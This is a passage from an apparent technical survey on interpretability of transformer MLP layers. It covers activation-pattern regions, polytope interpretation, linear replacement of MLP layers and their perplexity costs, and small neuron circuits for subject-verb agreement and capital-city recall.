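The same holds in deeper networks. Within one region of the first layer, a second-layer neuron's pre-activation is still an affine function of the input, so its boundary there is flat. In the next region the first layer applies a different map, and the boundary continues at a different angle. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that each pattern's region is convex by repeating this argument layer by layer. It also notes that neighbouring patterns occasionally produce the same affine map, for example when a whole layer is off in both. The two polytopes then merge into one linear region,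 which may not be convex. Most counts of regions count activation patterns, so they count such polytopes separately.

### How many regions a network has

For a single layer of $n$ neurons with $d$ inputs, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives the maximum number of regions as

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\min(d,n)} \binom{n}{i}.$$

Three neurons with two inputs can produce 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, as in the example. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is $2^n$ and every activation pattern can occur. A ReLU layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small (768 inputs and 3,072 neurons) could have more than $10^{748}$ regions.

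Depth can multiply the number of regions, because a later layer can cut every region made by earlier layers. The tent function from earlier doubled its number of pieces with each repetition. More generally, a layer of $n$ neurons can produce a zigzag of $n$ straight pieces, each running the full distance between 0 and 1. The next layer repeats the whole zigzag inside every piece, so $L$ layers produce $n^L$ pieces. Five layers of four neurons can produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) uses a similar folding construction to derive a lower bound for an idealized piecewise-linear transformer with a fixed context.

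These large counts require very precise weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights of a network that computes a sawtooth function with exponentially many teeth, which greatly reduced the number of linear pieces. They also counted regions along straight lines through the input space of small networks being trained to recognize handwritten digits. The count stayed close to the total number of neurons throughout training.

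This is because a new region begins on such a line only where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. To create exponentially many regions, a typical neuron's pre-activation would have to cross zero many times, which would require either very steep slopes or small oscillations centred precisely on zero. Neither standard initialization nor gradient descent tends to produce these. In these experiments, each neuron's pre-activation crossed zero about once on average.

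For inputs with $d$ dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a random network with $N$ neurons has at most about $N^d/d!$ regions on average, whatever its depth. They then tried to raise the number by training networks to memorize random labels, a task for which many regions are useful. A network with 96 neurons and two inputs started with about $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions, as predicted, and training multiplied that number by only a small factor.

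But "surprisingly few" is relative to the exponential maximum. With 768 inputs and GPT-2 small's total of 36,864 MLP neurons, the same estimate exceeds $10^{1600}$.

The regions are also small. In the digit networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, so frozen-gate maps hold exactly over shorter distances in networks with more neurons. But crossing one boundary changes little, because the neuron that switches outputs zero there and the maps on the two sides differ only in the paths through that neuron. A frozen-gate map can therefore stay approximately right well beyond its own region.

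### Polytopes as the units of interpretation

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, introduced OpenBox, a method that treats a network as a set of linear classifiers, one per linear region, or polytope. It explains each decision by the weights of the classifier that made it, so all inputs in a polytope get the same explanation. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed polytopes as the basic units for understanding networks, in place of neurons or directions.

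They object to neurons because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions can be more coherent, but what a nonlinear network does with a vector also depends on the vector's length. In the three-neuron example, the points (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0.8) and (1.5, 1.5) lie in the same direction from the origin, but the outputs are 0.8, 0.4 and −1. Black and colleagues found a similar effect in InceptionV1. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. A direction may therefore keep its meaning only within a certain range, and the theory that features are directions doesn't specify that range.

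Superposition makes this more serious. When features overlap, a ReLU can remove the interference between them if the interference stays below the neuron's threshold, which depends on which other features are active and how strongly. A polytope specifies exactly which neurons turn on, but Black and colleagues argue that, because of this dependence, even a complete list of feature directions would not be enough to predict them.

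Black and colleagues label each polytope with a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on across one or more layers. Polytopes whose codes differ in only a few places usually apply similar maps, so the researchers suggest that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes rather than a single one.

If so, inputs with similar codes should have similar meanings. Black and colleagues clustered the codes of tokens in GPT-2 small and found clusters for decimal points in numbers, references to figures and tables, and spans of time. This is a little surprising, since the codes don't directly record the size of any activation. But clusters of ordinary activations were mostly coherent too, as were the directions that a standard factorization method found in one layer. The experiment shows that the codes carry meaning, but not that polytopes describe it better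 than directions do.

They also expected more boundaries between inputs with different meanings. To test this on pairs of images in InceptionV1, they divided the number of neurons whose on-off state differed by the distance between the activation vectors. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between those of the same class, and the difference grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

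Black and colleagues expected a vector to cross many boundaries, as its length was scaled, at the lengths where the predicted class changes. This mostly did not happen. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the origin and the original vector, and they became sparser as the vector grew, although the predicted class kept changing.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether polytopes were worth the added complexity, because they had no way to break a network into parts that one can understand separately. Clustering is a poor fit for superposition because it puts each input in one group, while many features can be active at once. Twenty features that can each be present or absent need only 20 directions, but they can combine in more than a million ways, and each combination could need its own cluster. Black and colleagues suggested searching for overlapping features within the spline codes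 instead, which would combine the two approaches.

### Almost as many patterns as inputs

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, counted activation patterns in a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to track matching brackets. Each MLP layer has 256 ReLU neurons. Over 220,738 samples, the first layer produced 67,313 distinct patterns and the second produced 145,834. That is an average of 3.3 samples per pattern in the first layer and 1.5 in the second.

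More samples would probably have revealed more patterns, since a layer of this size could have about $10^{61}$. Each pattern has its own 64-by-64 matrix, so writing out the matrices for the second layer's observed patterns would take about 600 million numbers, or 5,700 times as many as the model has parameters. A list of this layer's regions would also be almost as long as a list of the inputs.

Image classifiers can be even closer to one region per input. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) studied a range of networks trained on handwritten digits or small photographs, and found that almost every region contained at most one training image. The on-off patterns still had structure that simple algorithms could find. A clustering method that used only the patterns from ResNet-18 sorted the digits with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy was 70% with those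 from DenseNet-28.

These results show that researchers can group regions even when almost no two inputs share a region. But the networks had learned to separate those ten digits, so their neurons should carry information about which digit an input shows. A cluster that corresponds to the digit 7 doesn't explain how the network recognizes a 7.

### Consensus neurons in GPT-2 small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) looked for a small number of neurons in a language model whose on-off states could sort tokens. He ran GPT-2 small on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted a neuron as on if its GELU output was above 0.1. He also fitted the best linear map to each MLP layer and used the size of the remaining error to measure how nonlinear the layer was on each token.

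The errors had little smooth structure. On the most nonlinear tokens, polynomials of up to degree 7 explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11, the last layer. Clustering the layer 9 tokens and fitting each cluster separately didn't help.

The on-off states showed a clearer pattern. In layer 11, seven "consensus" neurons were each on for 75% to 99% of the most nearly linear tokens, but for only 16% to 26% of the most nonlinear ones. An "exception" neuron, number 2123, did the reverse, with 0.4% and 81%. Balogh then grouped tokens by how many consensus neurons were on, and measured how much perplexity rose when he set the whole layer's output to zero:

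| Consensus neurons on | Share of tokens | Exception neuron on | Length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

Balogh interprets this as binary routing. A linear map would do almost as well as the MLP layer when the consensus neurons are on, but the token needs the full nonlinear computation when they are off. Setting the exception neuron alone to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so it only indicates which case applies.

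The ablation results don't support his further claim that the layer contributes only noise when all seven consensus neurons are active. Removing the layer on those tokens still raised perplexity by 10%, and such tokens are common. If we convert the perplexity increases to loss and weight them by the number of tokens, tokens with six or seven consensus neurons active account for about 42% of the layer's total benefit, while tokens with none active account for about 5%.

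The evidence that the routing is binary is also weak. Balogh used the on-off states of eight other neurons to predict whether a token was among the 25% most nonlinear, and got 79.2% right, compared with 78.8% using their exact activations. He concludes that reducing the activations to on or off loses almost nothing. But always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so the exact activations added only 3.8 percentage points that could be lost. The exact activations were better at predicting the length of the MLP's output, explaining 36% of the variance, compared with 22% for the on-off states.

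Balogh compared his consensus and exception neurons with 1,000 random sets of neurons that were active about as often. None matched the real set's steep change in the exception neuron's activity. This comparison favours the real set, because he chose it from 3,072 neurons for its large differences between linear and nonlinear tokens. A fairer control would apply the same search to a network without the proposed structure.

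He found a related pattern in layer 0 and layers 7 to 10, usually with one to three consensus neurons, but not in layers 1 to 6. He reports that the pattern did not replicate cleanly in GPT-2 Medium and Large. However, he tested neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 small, and these numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the larger models might have the pattern in other neurons or not at all. The study is a reason to look for such neurons in other models, but one small GELU model can't establish how MLP layers generally work. Even in GPT-2 small, the number of active consensus neurons indicates how nonlinear the layer is for a token but doesn't identify which map the layer applies.

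### Models without exact regions

Most current language models have no exact linear regions, because the gates of GELU and SiLU change continuously. Whether a GPT-2 neuron counts as "on" therefore depends on a threshold the researcher chooses. Balogh's pattern in layer 11 held at thresholds from 0.01 to 1, although it was much weaker at the top of that range.

One reply is to make the regions soft. Black and colleagues cite work by Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) in which an input belongs to each region with some probability, and the network applies the average of the regions' maps, weighted by those probabilities. A GELU neuron's gate can serve as its probability of being on, but the average for a whole layer is then the same as the frozen-gate map. If 100 neurons are partly on, the input is spread over $2^{100}$ activation patterns, so soft regions don't reduce the number of regions to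 list.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose approximate regions instead. They replace each smooth activation function with a small ReLU network, chosen so that the model's outputs barely change on a given set of texts. The resulting regions depend on the accuracy of the approximation, because cutting the error to a quarter takes about twice as many straight pieces, which creates more regions.

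Ma and Wolfinger also group the regions, labeling each one with the token the model would predict if the position could attend only to itself from that layer on. This shortens the list, since there can't be more groups than tokens in the vocabulary. But regions that apply very different maps can get the same label, and the label gives only the result of the remaining layers, not how they compute it.

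Gated linear units add a difficulty even when the gate uses ReLU. A ReGLU layer has exact activation patterns, but its neurons multiply two linear functions of the input, so the layer computes a quadratic function inside each region instead of an affine one. To recover linear regions, researchers would also have to approximate the multiplication with a piecewise linear function.

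## How close trained MLP layers come to linear maps

If one matrix could replace an MLP layer on every input, researchers would not need to list the layer's linear regions or explain its gates. With a matrix for each layer, they could expand a whole transformer into paths after freezing only its attention weights and normalization. Several researchers have replaced trained layers with such matrices one at a time, often with little loss in accuracy. But the loss may be small because the model barely depends on that layer, and losses grow quickly when several layers are replaced together.

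### One matrix for all inputs

A frozen-gate map is exact at one input and changes from input to input. A global linear fit is a single matrix $W$ and constant vector $b$ that come as close as possible to the layer's output on average over many tokens:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_i \big\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x_i) - W x_i - b \big\rVert^2.$$

The usual measure of success is $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the fit explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always predicting the layer's average output.

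A ReLU neuron can be fairly linear or strongly nonlinear in practice, depending on where training puts its pre-activations. If the pre-activation $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the neuron is on half the time, and the best straight line, about $z/2 + 0.4$, explains 73% of the output's variance ($R^2 = 0.73$). If the average pre-activation falls to −1.2 with the same variance, the neuron is on for only 12% of inputs, and the best line explains 30%.

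The best slope in the first case is 1/2, the average of ReLU's two slopes, 0 and 1. More generally, if a layer's inputs follow a normal distribution, the best single matrix is the average of the layer's Jacobians over those inputs. A single matrix therefore fits well when the Jacobian changes little across inputs.

### The claim that transformers are "secretly linear"

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported that consecutive layers of language models are related almost linearly. They took the residual stream vectors before and after each transformer block, centred both sets and scaled each to a total length of 1. With the results as matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, the score was

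$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2.$$

It was close to 0.99 in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families.

Most of that score can come from the residual connection, because each block only adds to the stream. Suppose a block adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream, and no linear map can predict any part of that vector. The block still scores about 0.99, because a linear map that leaves the stream unchanged accounts for about 99% of the result. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that blocks do add relatively short vectors, and that linearity dropped significantly when they scored only the added part.

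Extreme activations could inflate the score further. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces these huge values to early SwiGLU layers. They stay in a few coordinates of the residual stream until a late block cancels them, and the blocks in between typically add values to those coordinates that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Since the score weights coordinates by their variance, it would mostly measure how well these blocks pass on a few large numbers.

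*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) fits linear maps to blocks of Mistral 7B, a SwiGLU model, leaving out the residual connection. The $R^2$ was 0.17 for the first block, about 0.6 for the middle ones and 0.93 for the last. These scores come from the same 8,192 tokens used to fit the maps, which favours the maps. But each map takes only one token position as input, so it can't reproduce what attention brings in from other positions. The low scores may be due to attention as much as to the MLP layers.

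### Replacing one MLP layer at a time

Balogh (2026) fitted linear maps to the MLP layers alone in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, a separate study from the one on consensus neurons. He ran each model on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted a matrix to each layer by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. He then replaced a layer with its matrix, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured perplexity on other text.

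| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Rise in perplexity | Costliest layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

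GPT-2 Large tolerates having any one of its MLP layers replaced with a linear map. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degrades the model by less than 4%, but making the first layer linear ruins it. Balogh suspects that the two models differ because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP comes after attention and receives its output. The two families also differ in training data and in how they encode token positions, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

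A different matrix might harm the model's predictions less, because least squares minimizes the error in the layer's output rather than in those predictions. The fits are also somewhat noisy for the larger models. With 2,560 input coordinates and 10,000 tokens, a least-squares fit has about a third more error on new text than the best possible matrix would, if the part of the output that a linear map can't explain behaves like random noise.

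### A close fit can still be costly

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, computed exact least-squares linear fits for all 36 MLP layers of three small 12-layer models with a residual stream width of 768. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use GELU, and llama-160m uses SwiGLU. On held-out text, $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 and varied irregularly between layers. In GPT-2 small, it was above 0.99 in layer 2 and below 0.3 in layers 7 to 9. Pythia-160M has the same dimensions and activation function as GPT-2 small, but its last layer was the most linear.

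These profiles barely changed when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95. A layer's linearity therefore seems to be a stable property acquired in training. Fine-tuning can also change it. When Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each, the linearity of what the blocks add rose in all 28 cases.

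Whipp also put the linear maps into the models. The rises below are in points of perplexity, from a starting value of about 64 for GPT-2 small and 41 for llama-160m:

| Model | Layer | $R^2$ of the linear map | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
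| llama-160m | 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m | 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m | 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

In llama-160m, a linear map that explained 96% of the variance nearly tripled perplexity, while one that explained 56% raised it by about a fifth. Errors in the first layer pass through every later layer, which may account for some of this. Another reason is that $R^2$ weights each direction by its variance, and the model may rely on directions that vary little. Salfati tested this in GPT-2 small by keeping only the highest-variance directions of the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8. Keeping 256 of the 768 directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 145.

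A few extreme values can also produce a high $R^2$ by themselves. If a layer outputs a huge vector for a handful of tokens and small vectors for the rest, a linear map can reproduce that difference however nonlinear the layer is, because a straight line fits any two points. In layer 2 of GPT-2 small, $R^2$ is 0.996, but nearly all the variance lies along one output direction, and the median output coordinate has an $R^2$ of only 0.16. A linear map fits layer 0 of Pythia-160M more broadly, with a median $R^2$ of 0.89 across output coordinates.

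Measured nonlinearity also depends on how the researcher fits the map. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent, a linear map for layer 1 of GPT-2 small reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.25, although the exact solution reaches 0.95. The extreme values make gradient descent very slow, and Whipp estimates that it would need about 50,000 steps. A researcher who stopped early would wrongly conclude that the layer is strongly nonlinear.

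### Deletion as a baseline

If replacing an MLP layer with a matrix raises perplexity by 2%, the layer may be nearly linear, or it may contribute little to the model's predictions. Ablating the layer helps distinguish these cases by showing how much of the damage the matrix avoids. If ablation raises perplexity by 40%, the matrix has captured most of what the layer does, but if ablation raises it by only 2.5%, the matrix has captured very little.

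Balogh's perplexity results lack this baseline. He estimates from them that a linear map captures over 96% of the effect of GPT-2's middle MLP layers, but Whipp finds that the middle layers are the least linear in GPT-2 small, with an $R^2$ between 0.22 and 0.40 in layers 5 to 9. If GPT-2 Medium and Large resemble the smaller model, replacing their middle layers has little effect on perplexity mainly because each layer contributes little.

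In TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model, Whipp's linear maps for two layers explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, so they did little more than output the average. Even so, the replacements he tried raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. Judged only by the rise in perplexity, these layers would look more linear than the first layer of llama-160m.

Salfati's measurements on the last block of Mistral 7B come closest to the comparison one would want:

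| Change to the last block | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear map in place of the whole block | 1.71 |
| MLP layer deleted | 3.05 |
| MLP layer's output replaced by its average | 4.51 |

The linear map replaced the attention layer as well, yet it did less damage than deleting the MLP layer alone, so it captured some useful computation. But it still did more than half as much damage as that deletion, despite an $R^2$ of 0.93. Replacing the MLP layer's output with its average did more damage than deleting the layer, even though the average is always at least as close as zero to the real output in squared error. This is another sign that squared error is a poor guide to how much a replacement will harm the model.

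A SwiGLU model may be able to do without most of its MLP layers individually, but deleting several together substantially lowers its accuracy. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) collects results from earlier pruning studies. In one of them, removing eight MLP layers from Mistral cut its average accuracy on a set of tasks from 0.703 to 0.534, while removing eight attention layers cut it only to 0.697. For a Llama model, accuracy fell from 0.682 to 0.619 without the MLP layers and to 0.681 without the attention layers. The comparison isn't quite even, because an MLP layer in Mistral 7B has about four times as many weights as an attention layer.

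The first layers are an exception to that tolerance. According to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), deleting one of the first few blocks of Qwen2.5-72B or Llama 3.3 70B raises perplexity above 10,000.

### Rare tokens and Balogh's gate

An average increase in loss can also hide a few tokens on which the nonlinearity matters a great deal. Balogh measured how much the loss on each token rose when a linear map replaced the original MLP layer. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was a negligible 0.003. For one token in twenty it was 0.45 or more, which means the linear map cut the probability of the correct next token by at least 36%. Those tokens alone would raise perplexity by about 2.3%, roughly as much as replacing a whole middle layer does in this model. The small gains and losses on the other tokens must therefore nearly cancel.

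Balogh then trained a gate to select which tokens go through the linear map. The gate divides inputs with a hyperplane, as a ReLU neuron does, and sends those on one side to the linear map. It has only 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium. In the GPT-2 models, such gates sent 25% to 56% of a layer's tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%, and larger gates did no better.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a gate that picked 40% of the tokens at random would raise perplexity by about 40% as much as full replacement does. In a layer where full replacement raises it by 1.6% to 2.5%, that is 0.6% to 1%. Given one token that needed the MLP and one that didn't, Balogh's gates distinguished them only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gates did add something, since perplexity fell in 4 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, but by at most 0.1%.

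If the same words always needed the nonlinearity, circuit researchers could treat the layer as linear for all the others. Balogh looked for such words and didn't find them. In layer 12, he listed 221 tokens that occurred at least ten times and for which the linear map did much worse than the MLP on average. Of the 149 that also appeared in other Wikipedia articles, the linear map still did much worse on only 47, and it did better than the MLP on 40. The correlation between a token's performance gaps in the two samples was 0.04, and in a fiction corpus it was −0.06. Thirteen token properties, including frequency and part of speech, together explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the gap.

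Balogh's evidence does not fully support his conclusion that the need for nonlinearity depends entirely on context. In layer 12, a gate given only the token's embedding did almost as well as one given everything (0.568 against 0.579 on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing). The near-zero correlations can also be explained statistically, because an average over ten occurrences is unreliable when a few rare tokens account for most of the harm from replacing the layer with a linear map, and choosing the highest averages favors those that are high by chance. It is safer to conclude that neither the token nor a simple reading of its context predicts this harm well.

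### Fine-tuning after replacement

Balogh's most striking result is that GPT-2 Medium improved after losing four of its MLP layers. He replaced layers 10 to 13 by fixed matrices and trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text, using up to 117.9 million tokens. Measured on other Wikipedia text, perplexity changed as follows from the original model's 22.98:

| Version of the model | Change in perplexity |
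|---|---|
| Four linear layers, before fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Four linear layers, after 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
| Four linear layers, after further training | −13.5% |
| Original layers, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture of linear and original layers | −17.3% |

Balogh takes the improvement as evidence that the four nonlinear layers were "actively harmful". The control contradicts this, because the model improved more when it kept those layers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text improved the model's performance on such text, and replacing the four layers with linear ones reduced that gain.

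Whipp ran a similar control in GPT-2 small. He replaced layer 1 with a linear map and trained only that map on Wikipedia text, which brought perplexity 6.9 points below the original model's. Training the original layer the same way lowered perplexity by 20.7 points.

Only the gated version beat Balogh's control, ordinary fine-tuning, with a perplexity about 3% lower. Its gates blend the outputs of the linear maps and the original MLP layers, giving the linear maps an average weight of 64%. Because this model has both components, plus 262,000 trained gate parameters, it can do things that neither component could do alone. The result therefore suggests that adding a linear path helps, but it doesn't show that the nonlinearity did harm.

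The linear layers also transferred badly to other text. On passages from novels, perplexity was 38.6% higher than the original model's after the 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. Balogh attributes this to specialization during fine-tuning, but perplexity was already 36.7% higher before fine-tuning began. Matrices fitted to Wikipedia text probably don't approximate the layers well on fiction.

### Replacing many layers at once

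To multiply a model out into paths, researchers would need every MLP layer to be linear at the same time. When Balogh replaced 12 middle MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps together, perplexity rose by 246%. Replacing just one layer raised perplexity by at most 2.5% for most of these layers, and 12 increases of 2.5% would compound to about 34%. Fine-tuning reduced the 246% increase to 72%, and replacing the layers one by one, with some training after each, also gave 72%.

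Salfati saw the same thing in Mistral 7B. When he replaced five blocks in sequence, the $R^2$ of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points. He attributes this to errors from each replacement accumulating in the residual stream, and to later blocks receiving inputs unlike their usual ones, on which they are harder to approximate. A layer that is close to linear on ordinary text may therefore not remain so once earlier layers have changed.

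Replacing blocks with linear maps works better than deleting them. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replaced whole blocks of two SwiGLU models with linear maps and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks, which was 70.2% for both models before replacement.

| Blocks changed | Mistral 7B, deleted | Mistral 7B, linear | Llama 3.1 8B, deleted | Llama 3.1 8B, linear |
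|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 32 | 65.5% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| 8 of 32 | 56.2% | 59.4% | 40.2% | 59.3% |
| 12 of 32 | 37.3% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 50.4% |

The linear maps recovered between 13% and 64% of the accuracy that deletion lost. Some of that gain may come from the choice of blocks, since the two methods select them by different criteria. The blocks also include attention, so the figures don't measure how well a linear map can replace an MLP layer alone.

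*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced several consecutive blocks with a single matrix. At 25% compression and without retraining, Llama 2 7B kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score. This average overstates how well the method preserves performance, because on one of the ten tests the original model was already at the level of guessing and had no above-chance accuracy to lose. On a test of choosing Chinese idioms, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 25.2%. The matrix also acts only on the output of the last MLP layer before the removed blocks, while the rest of the residual stream passes through unchanged. The result is therefore better evidence that Llama 2 can do without some of the refinements its later layers make than that the removed MLP layers were linear.

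## Individual neurons as the parts of a circuit

Since matrices can't replace all of a model's MLP layers at once, a circuit that passes through those layers has to include some of their nonlinear parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for years most researchers avoided them because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Recent results show that a few hundred neurons can implement a simple behaviour, but not that anyone can interpret those neurons on every input.

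### Why features might line up with neurons

If no activation function stands between two matrices, the axes of the hidden vector don't matter. Inserting a rotation $R$ and then undoing it leaves the function unchanged:

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 R^{-1})(R W_1).$$

With ReLU in the middle, rotating the hidden vector and then rotating it back no longer cancel out. ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 90 degrees, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

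The MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to align with them. A neuron that carries one feature can apply a threshold to that feature alone. If the model spreads features over many neurons, each neuron applies its threshold to a mixture, and the features distort one another. The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates, so there is less reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

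Superposition works against this alignment, because a model that stores more features than it has neurons has to let them share neurons.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that Geva and colleagues showed in 2021 that MLP layers act as key-value memories. A neuron's input vector is the key, which matches certain inputs, and its output vector is the value that the neuron adds to the residual stream when those inputs occur. If every key matched one recognizable thing, a researcher could read the layer like a lookup table.

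Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from the image classifier ResNet50, where one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. In a circuit diagram, a strong connection into the second neuron could concern clocks, birds or locks.

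Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the activation function. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), they replaced the usual function with SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its share of a softmax over the layer's neurons:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_k = z_k \cdot \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 1. This favors putting a feature on one neuron instead of spreading it over four.

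In randomized, blinded tests, SoLU significantly increased the share of neurons that people could match to a concept on quick inspection, with little or no loss of performance. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues found evidence that it made some features easier to read by hiding others. The formula makes this plausible because SoLU shrinks a feature spread across many neurons without removing it, and later weights can amplify what remains.

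Many researchers then turned from neurons to learned features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues compared 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and found the features significantly easier to interpret. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda wrote that if a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, a circuit of such features becomes too large to handle.

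### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested the belief that neuron circuits must be large. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard subject-verb agreement benchmark with four sentence templates. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do". The score is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

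For each template, they took 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to the score. They kept the units with the highest estimates as the circuit. To measure its faithfulness, they ran the model on 40 new pairs with every other unit held at its average activation. They also ablated only the circuit to check that the behaviour disappears.

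Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used those output coordinates as the "neurons", which put neurons at a large disadvantage. A single neuron writes to all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so preserving its effect can require thousands of output coordinates.

SAE features still had a small lead, but it disappeared when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, the method that holds gates and normalization constant. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 per token, then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. They count a neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Neuron activations also gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

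This is good evidence that the choice between two verb forms depends on few neurons, but weaker evidence about how the model produces the verb. A neuron that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally doesn't change the score, so the circuit can omit everything that makes the model predict a verb at all.

The connections are also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is far too many to read. Some neurons are puzzling too. In one template, the highest-scoring neuron at the last word responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to Russian nouns and pronouns, including the words for "who" and "person".

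### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced a task with an intermediate step. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the model can answer by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used learned features to find this route in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

After excluding 12 neurons that were active on every task, the researchers found 257 that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers to the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions, written by a language model in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those found in Claude.

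To test the groups, they multiplied the activations of each by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways consistent with the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

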